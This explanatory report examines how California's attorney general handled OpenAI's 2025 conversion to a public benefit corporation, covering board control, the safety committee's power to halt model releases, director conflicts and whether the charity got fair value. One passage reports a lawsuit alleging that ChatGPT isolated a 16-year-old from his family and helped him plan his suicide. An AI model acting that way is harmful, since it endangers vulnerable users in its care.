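# How Rob Bonta's handling of OpenAI's restructuring was judged

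## What did Bonta have to decide, and what did he agree to?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. In October 2025 it finished turning its business into a for-profit corporation with ordinary shares. Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, could have gone to court to oppose the change, but he agreed not to in exchange for signed commitments from OpenAI about who would control the business, how it would handle safety and what it would report to the state. AI safety advocates, former OpenAI employees, law scholars and California nonprofits have disagreed since then about whether he got enough. On November 16, 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. He named the charity and the company as defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity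 failures* (2026).

### Why a state attorney general had a say

A charity has no owners. Its directors control its property but may use it only for the charity's stated purpose. OpenAI's founders filed a certificate of incorporation in Delaware on December 8, 2015, that "irrevocably dedicated" the corporation's property to developing AI for the public benefit. The clause appears in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a legal request to Bonta from a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders. OpenAI has since reworded the purpose. Its mission, which is legally binding, is now to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI (2024) defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

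Such a purpose binds only if somebody can enforce it. American law does not normally let members of the public sue a charity for straying from its purpose, and state law makes enforcement the attorney general's job. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's Government Code gives the attorney general "primary responsibility" for protecting charitable assets, as the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen pointed out in a letter to Bonta's office.

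Delaware and California both had grounds to oversee OpenAI. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, so that state's law governs its certificate of incorporation and its directors' duties. California's charity supervision statute covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. The petitioners added that OpenAI had built up its assets in California and had little contact with Delaware. In its agreement with Bonta, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI accepted that the nonprofit "operates and holds charitable assets in California". Under the same agreement, Delaware law sets the standard for the directors' duties. So California mainly supervises the charity's property and Delaware its directors' conduct, though the two roles overlap a good deal and both attorneys general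 can act to protect the mission.

Their authority over OpenAI's business depends on the charity's control of it, and this limit shaped the whole dispute. OpenAI wanted to turn the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025), in The Philadelphia Inquirer, explains that directors of a PBC do not have to put investors' returns first and may favor the public purpose even at a cost to profits. But they owe the public no duty that the public's representatives can enforce. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance the two, and shareholders mostly want returns. Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of former OpenAI employees, lawyers and AI safety advocates, warned both attorneys general in an open letter that they would lose their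 power to protect the public from the business if it left the charity's control. Bonta was therefore deciding, among other things, whether his office would have any say over OpenAI's business in later years.

### From the first plan to the second

The structure Bonta was reviewing dated from 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control to raise money from investors. Caps limited how much profit those investors could earn, and everything above the caps went to the nonprofit. At the time, OpenAI thought it would need about $10 billion to build AGI. By 2024 it needed far more, and it said investors at that scale wanted conventional shares.

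Reuters reported in September 2024 that OpenAI planned to move control of its core business out of the nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9. On December 6, Christopher Lamerdin, one of Bonta's deputies, wrote to OpenAI to ask how it planned to transfer assets out of the charity and what those assets were worth, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. He requested a reply by January 8. Bonta's office would not say whether OpenAI sent one.

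OpenAI published its plan on December 27, 2024. The new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would no longer run the company. It would in effect become a wealthy grant-maker, with shares in the PBC and a staff to pursue charitable projects in health care, education and science.

Opposition grew through the spring of 2025. The nonprofit coalition filed its petition on April 9, and the Not For Private Gain letter followed later that month. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, was already suing to block the restructuring. Bonta's office declined to join him but continued its own review, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, a Reuters story.

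On May 5, 2025, OpenAI gave way on the central point and said the nonprofit would keep control. It still planned to turn the business into a PBC and remove the profit caps. In the announcement, OpenAI (2025) credited conversations with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Jennings later described her and Bonta's part more strongly, as "engagement and prompting". It is hard to say how much Bonta contributed to the reversal, because the two offices negotiated in private while the public campaign was at its height. The reversal was also only partial. In a follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain objected that the PBC's directors would still have no primary duty to the mission unless OpenAI wrote one into the company's certificate.

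While the two offices were reviewing the revised plan, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death by suicide in April 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and helped him plan his suicide. Bonta and Jennings met OpenAI's lawyers in Delaware in the first week of September, and on September 5 they wrote to the company's board about Raine's death and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. "The recent deaths are unacceptable," they wrote (WHYY, *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*). They treated the safety of a consumer product as a matter of charity law, arguing that OpenAI's charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely, and said their offices would enforce that obligation. They also reminded the board that its restructuring plan was still "subject to review" (Singer, Stempson and colleagues,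 2025, *Too Much Chatter?*).

Bonta's public tone softened within weeks. He met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other senior staff that month. In a Bloomberg News interview afterwards, published in Insurance Journal as *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025), he said he felt "encouraged" and that Altman had seemed "authentically committed" to fixing the problems. He also observed that OpenAI had a motive beyond its users' safety for making changes. The company needed his acquiescence to restructure, and he was evidently aware of the leverage this gave him.

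OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction on October 10 and 13. Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the agreement on October 27, and the next day OpenAI announced that the restructuring was complete.

### The new structure

The nonprofit changed its name from OpenAI, Inc. to OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation's hold over the business has two separate parts, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them.

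One part is control. The Foundation owns a special class of shares, Class N stock, which carries the right to appoint the PBC's directors and to remove them. The other part is money. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 percent of the PBC's ordinary equity at closing, worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, a right to further shares if OpenAI's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, slightly more than the charity, and current and former employees and other investors had the remaining 47 percent. (By the end of 2025 the Foundation's equity and share rights together came to about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).)

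Seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the PBC's board when the restructuring closed. The exception was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. One of the seven was to leave the PBC's board within a year. OpenAI defended the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance. It did not respond when CalMatters asked what safeguards would preserve the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

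Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure, the first proposal and the outcome roughly as follows.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full, down to management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the PBC's directors; approval rights on safety and security |
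| Nonprofit's financial claim | Small equity stake, plus all profits above the caps | Shares in the PBC | 26 percent of the PBC, plus the warrant |
| Reach of the attorneys general | The business, through the nonprofit | Almost none | The nonprofit's use of its powers, plus the signed commitments |

The outcome is much better for the public side than the December 2024 proposal, but it gives the public side less control, and quite possibly less money, than the structure OpenAI had operated under since 2019. Many of the disagreements about Bonta's performance arise because critics differ on which of the two they compare the outcome with.

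### The terms

The agreement is a 28-paragraph contract in which OpenAI makes promises and Bonta agrees, in paragraph 22, not to object to the restructuring, provided that the information OpenAI gave him was complete. No judge approved the contract. Elizabeth Kim, a senior assistant attorney general, signed it for California, and Renny Hwang, a deputy general counsel, signed it for OpenAI.

The Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors as long as it holds the Class N stock. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create new shares that vote on directors.

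The PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt the release of a model.

The terms require the PBC to provide, free, the research, AI models, services and staff the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

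The PBC must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and leaders of both the PBC and the nonprofit must be available for regular meetings with Bonta's office. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to certain major changes, such as a change of control.

OpenAI also promised to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the PBC in California, subject to their directors' legal duties. Six of the agreement's nine introductory recitals are about OpenAI's jobs, taxes, growth and attachment to the state, so the subject plainly mattered to the people who drafted it.

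### How Bonta and Jennings defended the result

Bonta explained his decision on October 28 in a statement that the California Department of Justice published as *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). He said his office had spent a year and a half investigating, first the original plan and then the revised one, and had negotiated extensively. That would put the start of the work in the spring of 2024, well before the December 6 letter. He said he had secured three concessions: charitable assets would go to their intended purpose, OpenAI would prioritize safety, and the company would stay in California. Given these concessions, he said, "we will not be in court opposing OpenAI's recapitalization plan," as quoted by TipRanks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also quoted him as saying, "We will be keeping a close eye on OpenAI," to make sure it kept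 to its charitable mission and protected Californians' safety.

The headquarters promise differs from the other two because the location of OpenAI's offices doesn't affect whether a charity's property serves its purpose. It does affect whether California keeps its authority, since the state's charity law reaches out-of-state nonprofits through their business and assets in California. Bonta's published case emphasized the economic benefit more than this legal one.

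OpenAI's own account supports Bonta on one point, that the negotiation led to changes. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that the company had made several changes because of the discussions and was better for them. OpenAI had reason to be gracious, having just secured its regulators' consent, but the documents do show that the terms changed between the December 2024 plan and October 2025.

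Jennings issued a parallel "Statement of No Objection" the same day. She had hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the transaction. She said she aimed to put the safety mission ahead of the PBC's financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control, and see that it got fair treatment in money and access to technology. The commitments she listed closely match the core of Bonta's agreement, but they do not include a California headquarters. Her spokesperson, Mat Marshall, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that state intervention at this level "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals. So neither office had much precedent for a charity that controlled a company worth around $500 billion.

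### Who judged him, and what they wanted

Not For Private Gain wanted Bonta to keep the nonprofit in charge of the business, under a duty to the mission that he could enforce. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organizations (San Francisco Foundation, *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*), wanted him to sue, halt the restructuring and move the charity's full value to independent nonprofits. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said this demand rested on "serious misconceptions". Public Citizen wanted OpenAI to give up its nonprofit status and pay a separate charity for control of the business. Legal critics of the conversion wanted Bonta to hold OpenAI to its existing purpose. A Bloomberg Law commentary, *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, explained that a charity can ordinarily change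 its purpose only with a court's approval. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wanted a much better price for the nonprofit, which he put at more than half of the company's shares in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Two of OpenAI's competitors, Musk and Meta, wanted the conversion stopped. Meta argued that startups would otherwise learn to use a charity's tax privileges until they became profitable.

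## Did the agreement protect safety and the nonprofit's control?

In a statement published by the California Department of Justice, Bonta promised that safety "will be prioritized". That promise depends almost entirely on paragraphs 8 to 11 of the agreement, which give the nonprofit real power over decisions about safety. The nonprofit has much less power over the rest of the business than before, and even its safety powers depend on a few directors, most of whom also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

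### The safety clauses

In a letter sent after OpenAI's reversal of May 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025) explained why letting the nonprofit choose the PBC's directors would not be enough. By default, directors have the same duty to balance the public purpose against investors' returns, whether the nonprofit or investors elect them. If that duty leads a director to put profit first, the nonprofit can fire her, but her replacement will have the same duty in the same circumstances. The group therefore asked the attorneys general to make the mission the directors' primary duty. OpenAI's old for-profit subsidiary had such a rule in its operating agreement, which gave the mission "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

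Paragraph 8 meets the request only for decisions on safety and security. In those decisions, the directors may not weigh "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" against the mission, according to the text that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed. The rule is part of the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding document. In all other decisions, the directors balance the mission against other interests as usual.

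Under paragraphs 9 to 11, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he may attend all its meetings as an observer and receives the information that its directors regularly get. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand safety measures or halt a model's release even where the applicable risk thresholds would allow the release.

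Several people who had fought the restructuring welcomed these clauses. In its November 2025 assessment, Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement over OpenAI's original restructuring proposal" and the approval right the most important change, though it still thought the restructuring went against the charitable mission. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 and helped organize the group's letters, described paragraph 8 and the power to halt releases as "silver linings" in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Todor Markov, another former employee, said the outcome was better than he had expected. CalMatters reported that Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, found it unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee a company in this way and thought the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee.

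It is uncertain, though, how far the committee's powers reach. Paragraph 9 defines them by referring to a resolution of the nonprofit's board dated September 15, 2024. OpenAI had still not published that resolution when Not For Private Gain (2026) asked for it again, and the agreement reproduces only a phrase from it about overseeing safety "processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. The approval right has to be "consistent with current practice" from before the restructuring, and outsiders don't know what that practice was.

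Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who co-wrote the group's assessment, argued in 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *OpenAI* that the vague wording may help the committee, since it arguably lets members decide what counts as a safety issue. That is a fair reading, but OpenAI's lawyers could offer a narrower one in a dispute, and the public would have no text to check it against. Bonta is better placed because OpenAI must send his office the contract and notify it before making any material change to the committee's authority.

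Some important decisions clearly fall outside paragraph 8. Not For Private Gain gives the example of lobbying. If OpenAI were deciding whether to campaign against an AI safety bill, its directors could probably weigh what the bill would cost investors. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, made a broader complaint in Fortune (2026) that OpenAI now ranks profit above product safety. That is the reverse of the directors' legal duty on product safety under paragraph 8, but it could still be a fair description of how the company behaves.

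### Choosing and removing directors

Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board could direct the for-profit subsidiary's business because the nonprofit wholly owned the entity that managed it. Paragraph 2 of the agreement instead gives the nonprofit the power to choose the directors who run the PBC. Not For Private Gain had warned in May that this kind of control is weaker, quoting the Delaware Supreme Court's remark that shareholders' control is "often latent and indirect in form".

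The vetoes in paragraph 7 protect the power to appoint from being weakened. Besides sales of the company and changes to its mission, they cover amendments to the PBC's governance guidelines, the issuing of new Class N stock, and changes to the certificate that would particularly harm whoever holds that stock. But paragraphs 2 and 7 apply only while the nonprofit holds the Class N stock, and the agreement lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give it up.

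The nonprofit's share of the equity is a poor guide to its control, because ordinary shares carry no right to appoint directors and only a limited right to remove them. Fortune nonetheless reported that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control" because it kept a 26 percent stake. Paragraph 2 gives the nonprofit the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them, a difference Obsolete missed when it reported that the nonprofit alone could do both. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the PBC's certificate lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which means at most two directors a year on a board of seven or eight.

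The group worried that investors would use this power against directors they thought took the mission too seriously. Whitmer thought that would be hard, and the arithmetic supports him. If the Foundation voted its 26 percent to keep a director, investors trying to remove her would need about 90 percent of the remaining shares to reach two-thirds of the total. Microsoft would need the votes of nearly all the other shareholders, including employees. The required share would fall as the Foundation's stake shrank, to about 78 percent if the Foundation held 15 percent, for example. If they removed her, the nonprofit alone would still choose the replacement.

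### The same people on both boards

The overlap between the boards threatens the nonprofit's control more than investors do. At closing, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so almost everyone with the power to fire the PBC's directors was one of them. Hedley thought this significantly undermined the nonprofit's power to hire and fire. Not For Private Gain added that if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the company, this power would mainly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover. The Class N stock is therefore useful to OpenAI's leaders even if it doesn't serve the public.

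Among the deal's defenders, Markov pointed out that the nonprofit's directors still owe a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. Whitmer noted that related companies often share directors, and that sharing them could even speed things up, because a conscientious director could tell the PBC's managers that she was now acting for the nonprofit and that they had to comply. Paragraph 21 also requires directors who sit on both boards to train annually in their separate duties.

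The training is a weak safeguard. The PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it, and it can teach directors whom they serve without changing what they stand to lose. Markov's point about legal duty is better, but a breach would be hard to prove because a director who approves a risky release can usually give a mission-related reason.

Paragraph 14 reduces the overlap only slightly, by requiring one more director to serve on the nonprofit's board alone within a year. The Delaware Department of Justice set a similar condition, requiring at least two nonprofit-only directors, including the committee's chair. California's version specifies a "current" director, so OpenAI could comply by taking an existing director off the PBC's board, and under OpenAI's plan that person would stay on as a non-voting observer. Not For Private Gain had hoped for a newcomer with relevant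 expertise. An AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, did later join the nonprofit's board and the committee, as he announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). Whitmer would have preferred the two boards to have only about two directors in common.

Critics outside the group were harsher. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, said the committee needed more independence and hoped for a body that felt no "pull toward profits". Bartlett had raised the same concern alongside his early praise, wanting to know who would be on the committee, how active they would be and what ties they had to OpenAI.

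Paragraph 15 is meant to address such ties by requiring most of the PBC's directors to be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no interest that could compromise their judgment. Paragraph 16 adds that only independent directors may sit on the PBC's audit, pay and nominating committees. However, the PBC's board decides who has a compromising interest. Obsolete counted four directors who plausibly fail the test: Altman, who is an employee, and Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo, whose businesses are OpenAI customers or could profit from its growth. All four were on the PBC's board at closing, when it had eight members, including Larry Summers, who has since left. On a strict reading, only half of that board would be independent, short of the majority paragraph 15 requires.

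Whitmer guessed that the attorneys general expected directors to handle these conflicts as companies usually do, by disclosing them and sitting out some votes. He also thought the wording was broad enough for Bonta to demand more independence later. A business tie doesn't determine how a director will vote. Rob Wiblin, who hosted the 80,000 Hours interview, recalled that D'Angelo had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023.

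D'Angelo also belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, which had four members when the deal closed. The others were Kolter, the chair; Paul Nakasone, a retired general with a cybersecurity background; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. Whitmer thought the team was "quite a good one" but doubted that four part-time volunteers could oversee a company of OpenAI's size without their own staff. Paragraph 13 partly remedies this by entitling the nonprofit to free help from the PBC, but borrowed employees would still depend on the company for their careers. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public sign that the committee had any dedicated staff.

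### A profitable model that the committee thinks unsafe

Suppose OpenAI has built a model that it expects to earn billions of dollars. Its managers have tested the model against the company's risk thresholds and want to release it, but the committee suspects the model would help amateurs make a biological weapon.

The committee has to learn of a safety problem before it can act on it. Under paragraph 10, Kolter gets the safety information that goes to the PBC's board, and the other three members get it as PBC directors. If managers keep a worrying test result from the board, the committee has to know enough to ask for it under paragraph 13.

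The committee must then decide whether to halt the release, which paragraph 11 allows even if the model has passed the company's thresholds. The agreement sets no voting rule for the committee, but an ordinary majority of its four members is three, so at least two of those voting to stop the model would also be directors of the company that wants to sell it. Paragraph 8 forbids them to consider the lost revenue, but they would still hear about it from colleagues, from investors and from managers warning that a competitor is about to release something similar. The warrant also rewards the nonprofit for growth, and Not For Private Gain worried that this would bias the committee toward speed.

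If the managers release the model anyway, the PBC breaks its contract with the nonprofit under paragraph 9. The nonprofit's board could respond by removing the PBC's directors under paragraph 2, but most of its members would be voting on their own seats or their colleagues'. Rather than defy the committee openly, the managers would more likely argue that the dispute concerned product quality or business strategy, where the committee has no veto. The unpublished 2024 resolution would then matter a great deal.

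Investors could not remove members from the committee. Shareholders can vote a director off the PBC's board, but the committee belongs to the nonprofit. OpenAI must give Bonta advance notice before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the agreement does not require notice of a change in its membership. If the nonprofit's board wanted the model released, it could therefore replace a member who objected without telling Bonta first. Its directors would have to reconcile this with their duty to the mission, and Bonta could challenge them if he learned of it.

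The committee can stop the model without asking a court, the shareholders or the chief executive. Whether it would do so depends on the courage of three people. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, which is some evidence that it will use its authority.

### AGI and the Charter

The committee's veto is all that remains of the nonprofit's broader power over AGI. Altman told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. If OpenAI had built AGI, the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it at all. Now the PBC can sell AGI like any other product, subject to the safety clauses, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, until 2032. Not For Private Gain called this "a poignant loss",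 but conceded that the old rule would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public.

How much was lost depends partly on what AGI turns out to be. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, a charity may never need to take charge of it, and Wiblin argued that governments could share out the gains better through taxes. If AGI arrives suddenly and gives its owner enormous power, control of it was the most valuable thing the nonprofit had. Whitmer thought both outcomes were possible and the sudden one likely enough to make the loss serious, and the attorneys general did little to prevent that loss.

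They did preserve the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles which promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions". 80,000 Hours overstated its force by calling it binding. Paragraph 4 only obliges the PBC to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain acknowledged that the promise would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally, and the certificate doesn't include it. Bonta could cite the Charter when he assesses OpenAI's conduct, but he would struggle to use paragraph 4 to make OpenAI stop competing.

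### Whitmer's two baselines

Whitmer, who knew these clauses as well as anybody outside the negotiations, said the outcome was certainly better than the December 2024 proposal. But he called it "in some sense a catastrophe" compared with the promise on which OpenAI was founded in 2015.

The founding promise sets a high standard because it doesn't require OpenAI to win, or even to build AGI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". On that view, investors' demands for ordinary shares didn't justify weakening the nonprofit, since a charity that puts the mission first should be willing to fall behind. Wiblin put the opposing case to Whitmer, that a company with a strong safety committee might do more good at the frontier than a purer one that had run out of money. Whitmer replied that OpenAI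 hadn't seemed to have much trouble raising money under the old structure, but that he didn't have the information to settle the point.

The agreement is harder to judge against the structure OpenAI actually had in 2024. The nonprofit had full control on paper, but its directors tried to oust Altman in 2023 and failed, and several of them then left. One of the podcast's listeners argued that the nonprofit had long lacked real control, and that directors might take a narrower power more seriously, particularly with two attorneys general watching. Whitmer found this reasonable but would still have preferred to hold OpenAI to its original purpose.

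He also said that OpenAI might have made the December proposal as an opening bid so that critics would later measure the result against it. Markov had evidently expected a worse result. Orson Aguilar of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, who wanted a nonprofit free of the company's influence, told CalMatters that nothing meaningful had changed.

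## Did the charity get fair value, and should Bonta have gone to court?

Aguilar's coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, had wanted above all to get the charity's money away from the company. In its petition of April 9, 2025, which the San Francisco Foundation published, the coalition asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's accounts, sue to halt the restructuring, establish what the charity's assets were worth and move them to nonprofits independent of OpenAI. It wanted the valuation to include the nonprofit's right to control the business and to reach at least $97.4 billion, the amount Musk and other investors had offered for the assets that February. A press release, Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025), put the assets at up to $300 billion. That was the reported value of all of OpenAI, so the figure included what the company owed its investors.

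The coalition's model came from California health care in the 1990s. When nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies, the state made them endow independent foundations with the value they had built up as charities. Blue Cross of California moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to Route Fifty. The California Wellness Foundation, which began with the charitable assets of the insurer HealthNet, signed the petition.

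In an open letter the same month, Not For Private Gain opposed any transfer of control. It argued that no sale price could make up for one, because money could no longer buy the influence over AGI that the nonprofit already had. The group compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. Bonta could not have satisfied both this group and the coalition, which would have let the business leave the charity if it paid in full.

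OpenAI answered the petition on May 15, ten days after agreeing to keep the nonprofit in control. It told Bonta that the coalition was attacking a plan that no longer existed. Musk's bid, which OpenAI called a sham, was irrelevant in its view because there would be no conversion or sale. OpenAI added that the 1990s cases relied on a statute about nonprofits that run health facilities.

The point about the statute is good, since it left Bonta with only general charity law. The claim that nothing was for sale is less convincing. OpenAI wrote in the same letter that the nonprofit would "exchange its current economic interests" for shares in the PBC. A charity that swaps one asset for another needs to know what both are worth, even if the swap isn't called a sale.

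### What the nonprofit swapped

Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit had a small equity stake and a right to all profits above the caps on returns. Not For Private Gain cites 2023 reporting that put the stake at about 2 percent. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, but they were warned that they might earn nothing. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at Northwestern University, told TIME that the subsidiary's operating agreement encouraged them to "think of investments in the spirit of donations".

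In October 2025 the nonprofit gave up the above-cap profits in exchange for the warrant and a 26 percent stake in the PBC, worth about $130 billion. This was much more than the $30 billion stake the press had reported in January, which Not For Private Gain puts at 9 to 19 percent of the company.

OpenAI has not published the details of the caps or the number of shares the warrant could bring, so outsiders can only make a rough comparison. The finance columnist Matt Levine once estimated that the caps would total about $272 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that was too low even then, and later investors would have raised the total, so the table also shows caps of $1 trillion as an illustration. It assumes that investors and the nonprofit eventually divide OpenAI's value, and leaves out the warrant, the old 2 percent stake and any new shares.

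| OpenAI's total value | New structure: 26 percent | Old structure, caps of $272 billion | Old structure, caps of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $228 billion | Nothing |
| $30.9 trillion (hypothetical) | $8.0 trillion | $30.6 trillion | $29.9 trillion |

At $500 billion, roughly OpenAI's value at closing, whether the nonprofit gained from the swap depends entirely on the caps. On these assumptions, it gains if OpenAI ends up worth less than about 1.35 times the total of the caps, and loses if OpenAI ends up worth more. The shares also have value now, whereas the nonprofit would have received profits above the caps only after investors had taken their full returns, if at all.

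The second row is a thought experiment by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete. He took the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth to the world and worked out OpenAI's share. In that scenario the caps would have sent the nonprofit nearly everything and left Microsoft less than 1 percent. The warrant's threshold is a value of about $5 trillion, so it would narrow the table's gap of about $22 trillion, but probably not by much. Lovely cites a report in The Information that the warrant could bring the nonprofit hundreds of billions of dollars at that threshold. Mowshowitz, who opposed the deal, called the $30.9 trillion calculation "deeply silly", partly because extra profits have diminishing returns.

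The caps could matter well short of that scenario, though. The swap leaves the nonprofit worse off once OpenAI is worth about $370 billion with Levine's caps, or $1.35 trillion with the higher ones. For comparison, Nvidia was already worth nearly $5 trillion when the deal closed. Altman said in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many competitors. Lovely replied that investors would hardly have fought to remove caps they never expected to reach. The investors' push is decent evidence that the caps were worth something, though they may also have wanted ordinary shares they could understand and sell.

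Mowshowitz judged the swap most harshly, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and thought a plausible case could be made for over $500 billion. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, estimated the loss at "tens or hundreds of billions". It said OpenAI might be one of the worst financial performers of any nonprofit in history because it had given private investors so much of what the public was due.

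Mowshowitz's figures are hard to reconcile with the $500 billion valuation at closing. He first thought that this valuation left out the nonprofit's interest, then corrected himself. If the whole company was worth $500 billion, a $250 billion loss means the nonprofit's old rights were worth $380 billion, or 76 percent of it. That is possible if most of OpenAI's value came from the chance of extreme success. His higher figure, a loss of more than $500 billion, would exceed the value of the entire company. It makes more sense at the $1 trillion valuation that OpenAI was considering for its stock market listing. With Levine's caps, the nonprofit would then have had $728 billion under the old structure and $260 billion under the new one. A loss on a historic scale is plausible, but it depends on caps that OpenAI has kept private.

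The $130 billion doesn't include the free help promised to the nonprofit in paragraph 13 of the agreement. The value of that help depends on how much of it a foundation that mostly gives grants can use. The same paragraph requires access to research and intellectual property to preserve its value, which probably stops the nonprofit from giving OpenAI's technology away.

### Who checked the price

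The public has seen no independent confirmation that the Foundation received fair value. The Delaware Department of Justice hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the terms independently, and Jennings then chose not to object, but her announcement includes neither a valuation nor Moelis's conclusions. In July 2026 two members of the coalition, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), wrote in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that "no independent appraiser confirmed the Foundation received fair value". That is right about the public record, but too strong if it means that nobody independent examined the terms.

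Bonta committed himself to even less. Under paragraph 22 of the agreement, his decision not to object relies on what OpenAI told him, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. Mowshowitz was disappointed that both attorneys general had "found this deal adequate" on the nonprofit's equity, but Bonta made no formal finding of his own.

This wording protects Bonta, because his promise not to object loses its basis if OpenAI misled him about the finances. It protects the charity much less, because a regulator who takes the company's word on price gives up the easiest chance to check it. The agreement mentions that Bonta had advisers but does not identify them. OpenAI had promised in December 2024 that independent financial advisers would set a fair valuation, so a detailed analysis may well exist. In May 2026 the coalition asked Bonta to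 commission an independent valuation before OpenAI sold shares to the public, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

### The argument for going to court

The legal case for refusal is that a charity's directors may make a restructuring like this only if it serves the charity's purpose, and OpenAI did not show that this one did. On this argument, Bonta should have sued, because he had the power to stop the restructuring and the job of protecting the charity.

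The first step is fairly secure. Not For Private Gain cited *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 decision in which the Delaware Supreme Court said that people who run a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Lovely wrote that, over a year of reporting, legal experts had repeatedly told him OpenAI should have to prove the restructuring would advance its mission. OpenAI did not really contest this standard, and argued that the restructuring met it.

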